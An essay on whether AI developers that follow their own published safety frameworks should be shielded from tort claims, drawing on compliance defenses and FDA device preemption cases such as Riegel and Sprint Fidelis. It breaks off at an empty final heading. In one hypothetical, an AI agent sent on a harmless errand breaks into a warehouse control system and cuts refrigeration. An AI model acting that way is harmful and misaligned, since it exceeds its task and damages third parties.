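# Should following a self-written safety framework protect AI developers from tort claims?

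## Tort claims, compliance defenses and developers' safety frameworks

A tort claim is a private lawsuit in which someone seeks damages for an injury or loss caused by another party's wrongful conduct or defective product. In the United States, most of these claims fall under state tort law, most of which judges made case by case. This law already applies to AI developers, and some legislators want to limit how far. SB 3444, a bill in Illinois, would protect certain developers that follow a safety protocol they wrote themselves. California's SB 813 proposed a shield for developers that meet third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Such rules are called compliance defenses because they reduce or end a defendant's liability if it followed a stated standard.

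Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks explaining how they test those models for severe risks (such as help with biological weapons), which test results would cross a danger threshold, and what safeguards they would then add. California and New York now require frontier developers to have these frameworks, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the developers still write the contents themselves.

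Ramakrishnan cites more than a dozen complaints against AI companies, many over suicides or killings that the plaintiffs blame on chatbots. In one, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle. Much of the law remains unsettled. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project on civil liability for AI. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of the common law.

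### Negligence and product defects

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm that the law compensates. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances. Judges often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand to think about this standard. Under the formula, a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) times the gravity of the injury (L), or B < PL.

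The formula does not always settle a case. In 2003 the pilot of a Staten Island ferry lost awareness at the controls, and the boat hit a concrete pier at full speed, killing eleven people. New York City argued that reasonable care did not require a second pilot in the pilothouse. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, applied the formula in *In re City of New York* (2008). It weighed a fairly small burden against a very small risk of very great harm and called the comparison inconclusive. It then turned to the "guideposts" of industry custom and government regulation, and relied on a Coast Guard rule that requires a second crew member on watch. The rule did not technically apply, because it covered paying passengers and the ferry was free. The judges used it anyway because the Coast Guard had the expertise to draw a line that they could not draw themselves. Outside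 standards usually enter negligence cases this way, and a safety framework would have to do the same.

Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If an AI model defrauds someone, the victim may therefore have no negligence claim, however careless the developer was.

Product liability, the other possible route, recognizes three kinds of defect. The Congressional Research Service (2014) defines a manufacturing defect as a production mistake that leaves an item short of its maker's own design specifications. A design defect is in the specifications themselves, so every unit has it. A warning defect means the label or instructions omitted or understated a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. No state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product, and Ramakrishnan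 doubts that the manufacturing category suits a model's behavioral flaws. The remaining categories are design and warning defects, for which courts mostly weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it removes, much as they do in negligence. Under either negligence or product liability, then, a developer will want to cite its framework to show that it took the right precautions.

### Regulations, customs and company manuals

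Complying with a regulation helps a defendant but rarely wins the case. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces this rule to an 1892 Supreme Court decision about a railroad that had taken every precaution a statute required at a crossing and still had to face a jury. The American Law Institute's restatements of tort law adopted the rule. In product cases, for instance, they treat compliance with a safety regulation as relevant to whether a product is defective, but not conclusive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes current law the same way. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that courts typically treat compliance as "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability.

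Breaking a regulation has a much stronger effect than complying with one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), someone who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people harmed. Critics have long complained that violation settles the question of negligence against a defendant when compliance does not settle it in the defendant's favor.

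Geistfeld's answer is the most useful idea in this literature for judging the AI bills. Most safety rules cover only some of the risks that a maker has a duty to consider. Suppose a rule covers only fire, which costs users an expected $100 per unit, and requires an $80 guard that prevents it. The product can also give electric shocks, at an expected cost of $60. A better guard costs $130 and prevents both harms, which total $160. It would not be worth buying for fire alone, but it is worth buying for both risks because the extra $50 prevents $60 of expected harm from shocks. A maker that fits the $80 guard has obeyed the rule but is still negligent, and a court can say so without disagreeing with the regulator about fire.

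Geistfeld argues, however, that compliance can be a complete defense if the agency considered the whole range of risks and feasible precautions and chose what it believed to be the best level of safety. In that case, the plaintiff is asking for a precaution that the regulators already rejected. Courts reached a similar result in some early railroad cases involving crossings with no unusually dangerous features. The defense therefore depends largely on who wrote the standard and what they weighed. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute called for a wider compliance defense because regulators have expertise and see the overall picture, while a jury sees one accident. That is a serious argument when a federal agency sets the standard, but it does not obviously apply when a company writes one for its own product.

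Not every state gives compliance as much weight as the default rule does. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) affirmed a judgment on the ground that evidence of compliance with government and industry standards remains inadmissible in product liability cases.

Courts treat compliance with industry custom roughly as they treat compliance with regulation. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank a barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. Weather broadcasts had predicted worsening winds, and four other tows had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the evening forecast because the only radio receivers on board belonged to their masters and did not work. Only one line of coastal tugs routinely supplied receivers. Learned Hand still held the tugs liable, because receivers were cheap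 and fairly reliable and a whole industry may lag in adopting a new device. An industry, he wrote, "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages." The modern Restatement similarly treats conformity with custom as evidence of care that does not rule out negligence.

If a whole industry cannot set its own test, a single company has a weaker claim to do so, and cases on internal policies support this. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the garden area of a Wal-Mart in Indiana, and her lawyers relied heavily on the store manual's detailed procedures for spills. The trial judge told jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. They awarded her $600,000, less 30% for her own share of the fault. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because a store may set rules stricter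 than ordinary care or make them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as looking tidy. The judges also pointed out that the standard is objective, so a company's own view of ordinary care can neither raise nor lower it. A company that sincerely thinks it is being careful enough is still liable if a reasonable person would have done more.

States differ on how much weight internal policies carry. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick*, Florida's Third District Court of Appeal described them as admissible and as some evidence of the standard of care. Texas is stricter, according to a defense-side survey on JD Supra, and its supreme court has held that a company's policy does not by itself establish the standard. The ferry case also fits the pattern. New York City failed to enforce its internal two-pilot rule, but the judges thought strict enforcement would have gone beyond reasonable care. The city lost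 because it had no policy in force that met even the Coast Guard's lower standard.

In most of these cases, plaintiffs use a company's own rules against it, whereas the AI bills would let the company use its rules as a defense. The JD Supra survey quotes a federal appeals court's fear that companies punished for breaking their own rules would rewrite their procedures "in such a manner as to impose minimal duties." A company that earns protection by following its own rules has the same incentive to write rules that require little of it.

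There is also a decent argument for giving frameworks some protection. A developer that writes candidly about a danger creates evidence that the danger was foreseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers' public acknowledgment of misuse risks to help plaintiffs show this. Plaintiffs also look for departures from a company's plans. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan, who favors negligence liability overall, worries that the threat of suits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else is well placed to find. Some protection for frameworks might reduce that problem, but it is hard to decide how much to give and what to require in return.

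### The ladder of compliance defenses

Compliance defenses differ a great deal in strength. Take a single case. A developer follows its framework to the letter and releases a model. Months later an AI agent running on the model, which its user had given some harmless errand, breaks into the control system of a cold-storage warehouse and turns off the refrigeration. The warehouse owner, who has never used the model, loses $5 million of stock. (Spoiled stock is property damage. Had the agent emptied the owner's bank account, the claim might fail for lack of a duty before anyone opened the framework.)

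Under the default rule, at the bottom of the ladder, compliance is only evidence. The owner must prove that a reasonable developer would have done more and that doing more would have prevented the loss. The developer can show the jury its framework and test records. The owner can reply that a competitor ran a cheap test that would have caught the behavior, an argument close to the one that defeated the tug company. The owner can also point out that the framework addressed other risks. The New York bill on frontier models, as AI Frontiers described it in 2025, aimed at harms such as mass casualties, billion-dollar damages and autonomous criminal behavior. A framework with a similar focus may barely cover a $5 million break-in, just as the fire rule didn't cover shocks.

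Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer acted properly unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. In a negligence case, the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so a bare presumption may add little beyond a favorable jury instruction. It becomes powerful when the statute also requires stronger proof than usual or allows only certain kinds of rebuttal, such as proof that the developer lied about its tests.

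With an affirmative defense, the developer must prove that it followed the framework, which is reasonable enough given that it holds the records. If it succeeds, the owner loses, even if every juror thinks that a careful company would have tested for this. The outcome depends on whether the developer did what the document prescribed rather than whether it was careful, so the quality of the document matters a great deal under this defense and any stronger protection.

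A safe harbor is a statute that bars liability for anyone who meets its listed conditions. It overlaps with the affirmative defense, since a defendant often has to raise and prove the conditions in much the same way. The practical difference lies in the conditions. If they are publishing a framework and filing reports, a judge may be able to check them from documents and end the case before the owner has seen any of the developer's internal records. If the statute makes an exception for recklessness, the owner will probably have to prove recklessness, which is much harder than proving a lack of care.

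Preemption is the strongest of these protections. Federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims, under the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Illinois therefore cannot preempt a claim and can only change its own tort law. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. Sreekumar and Horton's *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* describes the 1976 law on medical devices, which bars any state requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones on a device's safety or effectiveness. Courts count the duties behind tort claims as state requirements. Preemption is implied when Congress wrote no such clause but state law conflicts with federal law, or federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room. Both kinds affect the warehouse owner in much the same way, since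 a judge decides, as a question of law, whether the claim may exist. Under a clause like the one for devices, the owner could go forward only by showing that the developer broke a federal requirement that matches a duty under state law.

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, looked at a century of new technologies and found that Congress does not typically displace state law without putting a federal rule in its place.

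### Why drugs and medical devices are the comparison

American law has tried the stronger forms of protection from tort claims on a large scale in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and many devices before sale, with varying degrees of scrutiny. Premarket approval, its strictest device review, requires a maker to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, while 510(k) clearance requires only that the device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Courts have blocked most claims over devices with premarket approval. They have allowed claims over the warnings on brand-name drugs, but later blocked the same claims when the patient had taken a generic copy. Because patients with similar injuries have had very different chances in court, researchers can study how the protection affected safety and new products.

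The comparison makes the AI proposals look better than they should in one respect, because the FDA examines evidence about each product and can refuse to approve it. No federal law requires anyone outside the company to approve a frontier model before release, and Ramakrishnan calls the existing oversight "anemic and haphazard." The FDA's review may explain why protection from tort claims worked well for patients in some cases, and where it worked badly despite that review, it is hard to see why it would work better for third parties affected by an AI model that had no such review.

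## Riegel v. Medtronic: devices the FDA approved in advance

The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, went on sale in the United States in 1970, and about 2.2 million women used it over the next four years. Many became pregnant anyway, and some developed serious infections. A House report linked the device to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by mid-1975, and plaintiffs had filed more than 500 lawsuits by early 1976. The maker had not needed the FDA's permission to sell it, because federal law had required advance approval of new drugs since 1938 but left new devices mostly to the states. California began requiring its own approval of devices in 1970. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), which now blocks most tort claims over the devices that the FDA reviews most closely.

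Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III. The law's preemption clause, Section 360k(a), bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

The clause doesn't mention lawsuits. To tell whether it blocks one, a court has to decide whether a duty enforced through damages is a state "requirement". It also has to decide whether the FDA has required anything specific of the device, because otherwise state law has nothing to differ from.

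### Approval and clearance

A maker seeking premarket approval usually sends the FDA several volumes of material. The maker must include every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that it knows or should know about, a full account of the device's components and operation, a description of the manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA can ask for samples and more data and consult outside experts. It then weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks. It may approve a very dangerous device if patients have nothing better. For example, under a special humanitarian procedure, it approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children using it survived.

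After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety or effectiveness. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012), a maker may sometimes make a device safer before the FDA approves the change. The maker must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

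510(k) clearance is much less demanding than premarket approval. In 1976, Congress could not pull every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed it, so it let those devices stay. To keep their makers from monopolizing the market, it also let in new devices that were substantially equivalent to the old ones. The FDA compares the new device with the older one, but the older one may never have been reviewed for safety, and if it is dangerous, the new one may be too. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) notification. Both figures come from a 1987 congressional hearing, though the Court still cited the first in 2008.

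The lighter route soon became the usual one. According to a 1983 House report, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as substantial equivalents. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32. So a rule that protects only devices with premarket approval covers a small share of new devices, but that share includes many of those that can kill a patient if they fail.

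### Lohr: equivalence is not a safety review

In 1987 Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with a Medtronic Model 4011 lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The pacemaker failed on December 30, 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. The FDA had cleared the lead under 510(k) in 1982, within two months of Medtronic's notification. Lohr and her husband sued in Florida for negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

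Medtronic argued that every tort claim imposes a requirement and that section 360k(a) therefore blocks them all. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, called this implausible because it would have the "perverse effect" of giving immunity from design claims to an industry that Congress thought needed stricter regulation. He also noted that all 22 exemptions the FDA had granted from the section were for state statutes and regulations on the sale of hearing aids, which suggested that the section was aimed at legislation rather than lawsuits.

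The Supreme Court majority let the whole suit go ahead on narrower grounds. The FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form. It had found the lead equivalent to older ones, and it wrote to Medtronic that this finding did not "in any way denote official FDA approval." It also warned the company that suggesting otherwise to customers would break the law. Federal rules on manufacturing and labeling did apply, but they covered nearly all devices and were too general to displace Florida's duties of care. Where a Florida duty matched a federal one, it was neither different nor additional, so the clause did not preempt it.

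Medtronic lost, but five justices agreed across their separate opinions that ordinary tort duties can be "requirements" under the clause. That agreement mattered more later, because it meant the clause could bar tort claims over a device for which the FDA had set specific requirements.

### Riegel: the FDA's approval becomes the ceiling

In 1996, shortly after Charles Riegel had a heart attack, his doctor used such a device, a Medtronic balloon catheter, to widen his right coronary artery. According to the label, doctors should not use the catheter in arteries as diseased and calcified as his, or inflate it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times to ten atmospheres, and on the fifth it burst. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued Medtronic in 1999 over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture, and she continued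 the case after he died.

Most of the claims never reached a jury, because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994. If they had, the jury might well have blamed the doctor.

Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, first concluded that the federal government had set requirements for this particular catheter. Premarket approval is a safety review of an individual device, and the FDA then requires the maker to build the device with almost no deviation from the approved specifications. The 510(k) process in *Lohr* had neither feature. Scalia then concluded that the Riegels' claims relied on state requirements that concerned safety or effectiveness and that differed from the federal ones or added to them. A verdict for the Riegels would have meant that New York law required a safer catheter or a different label from the one the FDA had approved. Eight of the nine justices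 agreed on the result.

Scalia also gave the practical reason that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design," because the patients the device helped are not in the courtroom. Geistfeld's case for a complete defense partly supports him, since the FDA had weighed the risks and benefits of the whole catheter. But that argument works only for risks the FDA had evidence about when it decided. Justice Ginsburg noted in her dissent that the ruling left open what should happen when evidence of a defect appears only after approval, and several justices had raised the same concern at the hearing.

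Ginsburg thought the majority had misread the 1976 law. Congress passed it to protect patients, knew about the hundreds of Dalkon Shield suits, and said nothing about ending suits like them. It also created no federal compensation for people who could no longer sue. In her view, the preemption clause was aimed at California and other states that had started approving devices themselves. She also noted that courts had allowed tort claims over drugs for decades, even though drugs go through a review at least as rigorous. If the FDA's expertise was a reason to keep juries out of device cases, it should have been a reason in drug cases too. Scalia replied that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for drugs, which answers her legal point but not her policy one.

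Justice Ginsburg would instead have let the maker defend itself by using the FDA's approval as evidence of due care, or by showing that the plaintiff's theory conflicted with what the FDA had approved. Either defense would have given Medtronic a good chance in a case like Riegel's. Justice Stevens shared much of her view of the history and wrote that he found no sign that Congress believed lawsuits had impeded new devices. But he voted with the majority because he thought the statute's text covered tort duties.

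By then the FDA had switched from opposing preemption to supporting it. Its chief counsel, Margaret Porter, wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough review could miss problems, and that preemption would cost patients "a significant layer of consumer protection." The Congressional Research Service traces the reversal to court filings in 2003 and 2004, under the George W. Bush administration, in which the agency began to argue that premarket approval sets "a ceiling as well as a floor." The agency said its old view had not accounted for how detailed the review was. The review had been detailed in 1997 as well, so this explanation isn't very convincing on its own, although the agency also pointed to intervening court decisions. The majority said the statute was clear enough to decide the case without relying on the FDA's opinion.

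### Parallel claims and the limit set by Buckman

Under *Riegel*, patients can still bring only a parallel claim, which alleges that the maker broke both a federal requirement and an identical state duty. Suppose the FDA approved a wire on the condition that the maker weld it at 400 degrees, and the maker welded it at 300. A patient whose wire broke could sue for negligent manufacture, because the verdict would require only what the FDA already required.

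An earlier decision, *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), narrows this route. AcroMed made a bone screw device that the FDA twice refused to clear for spinal surgery. AcroMed and its regulatory consultant, Buckman, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts and applied again, this time for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them in 1986. Surgeons put them in spines, and injured patients filed some 2,300 suits, many alleging that the two companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use.

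The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted these fraud claims. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish false statements, and that it uses them with other goals in mind, such as getting useful devices to patients quickly. If applicants feared that a state jury would later judge their disclosures inadequate, they might send the agency a large volume of documents that it neither wanted nor needed. Justice Stevens agreed with the result only because the FDA had never found fraud or taken the screws off the market. He would have allowed the suits if it had done both, and he objected that the majority's reasoning would leave victims without a remedy even in that case.

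Under *Riegel*, a plaintiff must now show that the maker violated federal law. Under *Buckman*, the claim must also rest on a duty that exists apart from federal law, because enforcing the device law is the government's job. The welding case meets both requirements, because makers owed a duty to manufacture carefully long before 1976. A claim that the maker hid failure reports from the FDA is much harder to bring, because the duty to report to the FDA comes from federal law. Yet hidden failure reports are probably the best evidence that the FDA's judgment no longer deserves deference.

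Courts have disagreed about which claims survive preemption. In a study of 75 later rulings cited by the Congressional Research Service, courts found preemption in 77.3%. The claims that survived involved design changes the FDA had not approved, the maker's explicit promises about the device, or departures from federal manufacturing rules. None of these claims helps a patient whose device was built exactly as approved but turned out to be unsafe.

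### What an approval can leave unreviewed

The case for preemption depends on the quality of the FDA's review, which varies more than the 1,200-hour figure suggests. Sanket Dhruva, Lisa Bero and Rita Redberg examined the evidence for 78 cardiovascular devices that received premarket approval between 2000 and 2007. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports their findings that about two-thirds of the applications rested on a single study and that only 27% of the 123 studies were randomized. Most of the main outcomes were surrogates, such as whether a doctor had implanted a lead successfully, rather than direct measures of patients' health.

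After the original approval, makers change their devices by filing supplements, and over the years these can produce a device quite unlike the one in the original application. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar devices from 1979 to 2012, and 5,829 supplements. The median original approval had 50 supplements, and 37% of all supplements changed the device's design. They also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in a category that often involves significant design changes, and found new clinical data in 15 of them.

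*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) covered 373 devices from all medical specialties, first approved between 2008 and 2019, and their 10,776 supplements. Only 132 of the supplements, or 1.2%, were of the one type that requires clinical data. That percentage makes the system sound worse than it is, because two-thirds of the supplements were notices of manufacturing changes, and a change such as how a factory packs a sterile tray doesn't need a clinical trial. The figures for design changes are more informative. Of 1,635 supplements that the FDA listed as changes to the design or components, 18 went through the route that requires clinical data, 614 were in the category for major design changes, and 997 were in the one for minor changes. Devices with more supplements also had a higher risk of recall, though the study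 could not show that the changes were the cause.

The justices in *Riegel* did not discuss how much protection a supplement should provide, so lower courts had to decide. The most important case was about another Medtronic device, a wire.

### Sprint Fidelis

Implantable defibrillators detect dangerous heart rhythms and correct them with a shock delivered to the heart through a lead. The FDA gave premarket approval to Medtronic's Transvene lead system in December 1993 and then approved progressively smaller leads as supplements to that approval, including the Sprint Fidelis in June 2004. According to Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits*, patients around the world received about 268,000 Sprint Fidelis leads.

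Some of the wires fractured. A defibrillator with a fractured lead may fail to deliver a shock the patient needs, or it may deliver unnecessary shocks. The Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010) reported that one woman received 54. Removing a lead is also risky, because scar tissue grows around it. Medtronic attributed 13 deaths to the problem, including four from removal surgery, while MedCity News reported that the leads were implicated in more than 100.

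The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *In re Medtronic* (2010) describes the patients' allegations about the months before the recall. Robert Hauser of the Minneapolis Heart Institute and his colleagues published a report that the Sprint Fidelis lead fractured more often than other leads, and they took their concerns to Medtronic and the FDA. Medtronic wrote to doctors that surgical technique might be responsible and that the leads performed as well as its other leads. In May 2007 it asked the FDA to approve changes to the design and manufacturing. The patients said this request did not mention the high failure rate. The FDA approved the changes in July, and Medtronic kept selling leads it had already made. It filed 120 adverse event reports in September and recalled the product on October 15.

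Thousands of patients sued, and four months later the Supreme Court decided *Riegel*. In January 2009 a federal judge in Minnesota, Richard Kyle, dismissed the suits that had been gathered in his court. The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal and treated the 2004 supplement exactly like an original approval, because the FDA reviews both under the same standard. Its treatment of the individual claims shows how little room was left:

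- The patients said that Medtronic should have given stronger warnings. The FDA had approved the wording, so a duty to add to it was an additional requirement, even if federal law would have allowed Medtronic to do so.
- They said that Medtronic should have stopped selling the old version once it had approval for an improved one. The FDA had not ordered it to stop, so this duty was additional too.
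- They said that Medtronic had reported failures to the FDA late. That claim failed under *Buckman*.
- They said that the design was defective. The judges saw this as an attack on the FDA's own weighing of risks and benefits.

The manufacturing claim was a closer call. The patients blamed the way Medtronic welded the cables to the electrodes, but they could not identify a federal specification that it had broken. The specifications were in confidential approval files, and the FDA gave the patients only heavily redacted copies. The Supreme Court requires a complaint to contain enough specific facts to make the claim plausible. The majority accepted that this requirement could be unfair to a patient with a single broken device and no access to the files. It dismissed the claim anyway, because these plaintiffs said that every Sprint Fidelis was defective, conceded that the FDA had probably authorized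 the welding method, and had earlier told the judge that they didn't need Medtronic's documents.

Judge Melloy dissented on this point. He wrote that the patients needed only an unredacted copy of documents that no one disputed Medtronic and the FDA had. He thought hardly any patient could plead a parallel claim without one. In his view, the court had let more than two hundred potentially meritorious suits fail "on a technicality." His objection applies to any law that protects companies for following a document when only the company can see whether it did. It will come up again with AI developers, whose test records are mostly private.

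The patients were still paid. On October 14, 2010, the day before the appeal ruling came out, Medtronic (2010) announced that it would pay $268 million, including lawyers' fees, to settle the American cases without admitting liability. The agreement covered about 8,100 plaintiffs, or roughly $33,000 each before fees. Medtronic would have won in federal court if it had waited, but another appeal was pending in the Minnesota state courts and nobody knew how either would go. In 2007, before *Riegel*, it had paid $114 million to settle about 2,700 suits over a different line of defibrillators, or some $42,000 each. The injuries were different, so the gap is weak evidence of how much preemption reduced the settlement. The timing is stronger evidence of preemption's effect, because the patients' lawyers would have had almost no leverage if they had held out for one more day.

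### Essure, textured implants and a hip without protection

Bayer paid far more over Essure, a pair of small metal coils that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent birth control. The FDA gave the device premarket approval in 2002, and an estimated 750,000 women worldwide used it. Women reported chronic pain, heavy bleeding, coils that had moved or pierced an organ, and unintended pregnancies. In 2016 a federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed most of the claims but let those for negligent misrepresentation and failure to warn continue, and a California judge also let cases there proceed. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018. In August 2020 it agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to resolve roughly 90% of some 39,000 claims, again without admitting liability. Preemption had removed many of the legal theories, but the few that survived were still expensive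 to fight against tens of thousands of plaintiffs.

Allergan's textured breast implants carried a risk that takes years to appear. Some women with breast implants develop a rare cancer of the immune system, and most known cases have involved textured implants. In July 2019 the FDA asked Allergan to recall its Biocell implants. By then the agency had counted 573 cases worldwide across all makers, 481 of them in women with Allergan implants, and 33 deaths. Federal courts sent the American suits to a judge in New Jersey, who in 2021 dismissed some claims and let others go forward.

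The ASR hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had only 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* applied and patients could sue over the design. Its metal ball moved in a metal cup and shed debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, when British registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 by then. A Los Angeles jury awarded one man $8.3 million in March 2013. That November, DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 American patients who had already had the implant replaced.

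That is more than $300,000 per patient, about nine times the Sprint Fidelis average. Much of the difference must come from the injuries. Everyone in the hip settlement had gone through a second major operation, while the Sprint Fidelis suits included people whose leads had never failed. But DePuy also faced juries that could ask whether a careful company would have sold the hip, while Medtronic had won a federal judgment that no jury could ask that about its lead.

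### The attempt to reverse Riegel

In 2009 Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Medical Device Safety Act, which would have added a sentence to section 360k providing that nothing in the section should "modify or otherwise affect any action for damages" under state law. The change would have applied as if it had been in the 1976 law from the start and would have covered pending suits, including those over the Sprint Fidelis.

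According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the bill or the Riegels' side of the case included AARP, Public Citizen, state attorneys general and the National Conference of State Legislatures. The American Tort Reform Association reportedly called the bill "little more than an economic stimulus for personal injury lawyers." The research service also described a compromise in which Congress would leave the ruling in place and pay injured patients from a no-fault fund, as it did for vaccines when it restricted lawsuits over them.

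A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill. The bill's wording reappeared in 2010 in a broader FDA bill, which never left committee. By January 2012, nobody had introduced anything similar in the next Congress.

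## Measured effects of the device ruling on safety, lawsuits and new products

*Riegel* stayed in force, and it gave researchers something close to an experiment because it blocked most tort claims over devices with premarket approval (PMA) but not those over devices with 510(k) clearance. None of the three main studies makes the natural comparison, which is whether injuries from PMA devices then rose relative to injuries from cleared devices. Two of them examine approvals, lawsuits and new products after the ruling. The third measures injuries, but it follows a different set of changes, most importantly one in the 1990s that affected simpler devices such as hospital beds.

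Part of the reason is probably the data. The FDA puts most of the injury and malfunction reports it receives from makers and hospitals in a public database. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, counted 10.7 million reports from 1997 to 2020, of which 35% involved serious injuries and about 1.5% involved deaths. But the database does not show how many devices are in use, so a rise in reports may only reflect a rise in sales. A ruling on lawsuits could also change how many reports are filed, because patients may file them too and have more reason to do so when they are suing. Claims that *Riegel* made patients safer or less safe rely on indirect evidence.

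### Approvals of high-risk devices

If protection from lawsuits matters to device makers, it should matter most for the devices that would otherwise attract the most lawsuits. Elissa Gentry and Benjamin McMichael tested this idea in *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020). They compared the change in PMA approvals after *Riegel* in high-risk product categories with the change in low-risk ones, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if approvals rose by five in the high-risk categories and by three in the low-risk ones, the estimated effect of the ruling would be two, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

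Approvals rose more in the high-risk categories, which fits the theory that fear of lawsuits had held some products back. The coefficients were small, though, so the ruling explains a modest change at most. Gentry and McMichael used approvals as a proxy for applications, but approvals would also have risen if the FDA had begun reviewing risky devices faster or more leniently, even if makers had changed nothing.

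It is also unclear whether more approvals of high-risk devices are good for patients. Some treat people who have no other option, but others may be on the market only because their makers no longer pay for the injuries.

Gentry and McMichael also found that physicians' use of devices changed, and that the change varied with state tort law. This makes sense because a patient who cannot sue the maker may sue the doctor instead, and states differ in how much a doctor stands to lose. Protecting one party can therefore shift liability to another without reducing it. The doctor in *Riegel*, who had inflated the catheter past the limit on its label, would have been an obvious defendant.

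### Lawsuits after the ruling

The most direct evidence on lawsuits comes from a working paper by Galasso and Luo, which has a later journal version (Galasso and Luo 2026). They followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 across 2,089 of the FDA's narrow product categories, such as pulmonary valves. For each firm, category and year, they recorded whether the firm filed an original PMA or 510(k) application and whether it was defending mass litigation over its devices in that category. They counted only multidistrict litigation, in which a panel of federal judges sends similar suits from around the country to one court, as happened with Sprint Fidelis. The 215,483 suits in their data involved only 16 of the firms and 28 of the categories.

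To measure the effect of *Riegel*, they compared PMA categories with high-risk 510(k) categories. After 2008, the yearly probability that a firm was in active litigation fell by 3.1 percentage points in the PMA categories relative to the 510(k) categories. This difference is large, given that the probability across the whole dataset was only 0.4%. It is also unlikely to be due to chance.

This estimate is relative to cleared devices, however, so it would be the same if suits over PMA devices had stayed level while suits over cleared devices had increased. Some very large cases in those years did involve cleared devices, such as DePuy's metal hip, recalled in 2010. The choice of comparison group makes this problem worse. Galasso and Luo classed a firm's cleared devices as high-risk if they drew more than 1,200 adverse event reports over the whole period, including the years after *Riegel*.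 That rule selects products that went badly wrong, some of them after 2008, and those products are the most likely to end up in court. They applied no such filter to the PMA categories. The ruling very probably did reduce lawsuits, given how many claims judges dismissed because of it, but the true effect may be smaller than 3.1 points.

The data also leave out state courts. Galasso and Luo estimate that plaintiffs filed about 525 device cases in state courts in 2018, compared with 34,448 in federal courts. The state figure is a rough calculation from national percentages. Preemption may also push some plaintiffs toward state courts, where they hope judges will read *Riegel* more narrowly. Women with Essure coils, for instance, sued in California state court as well as in federal court.

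### New products during and after litigation

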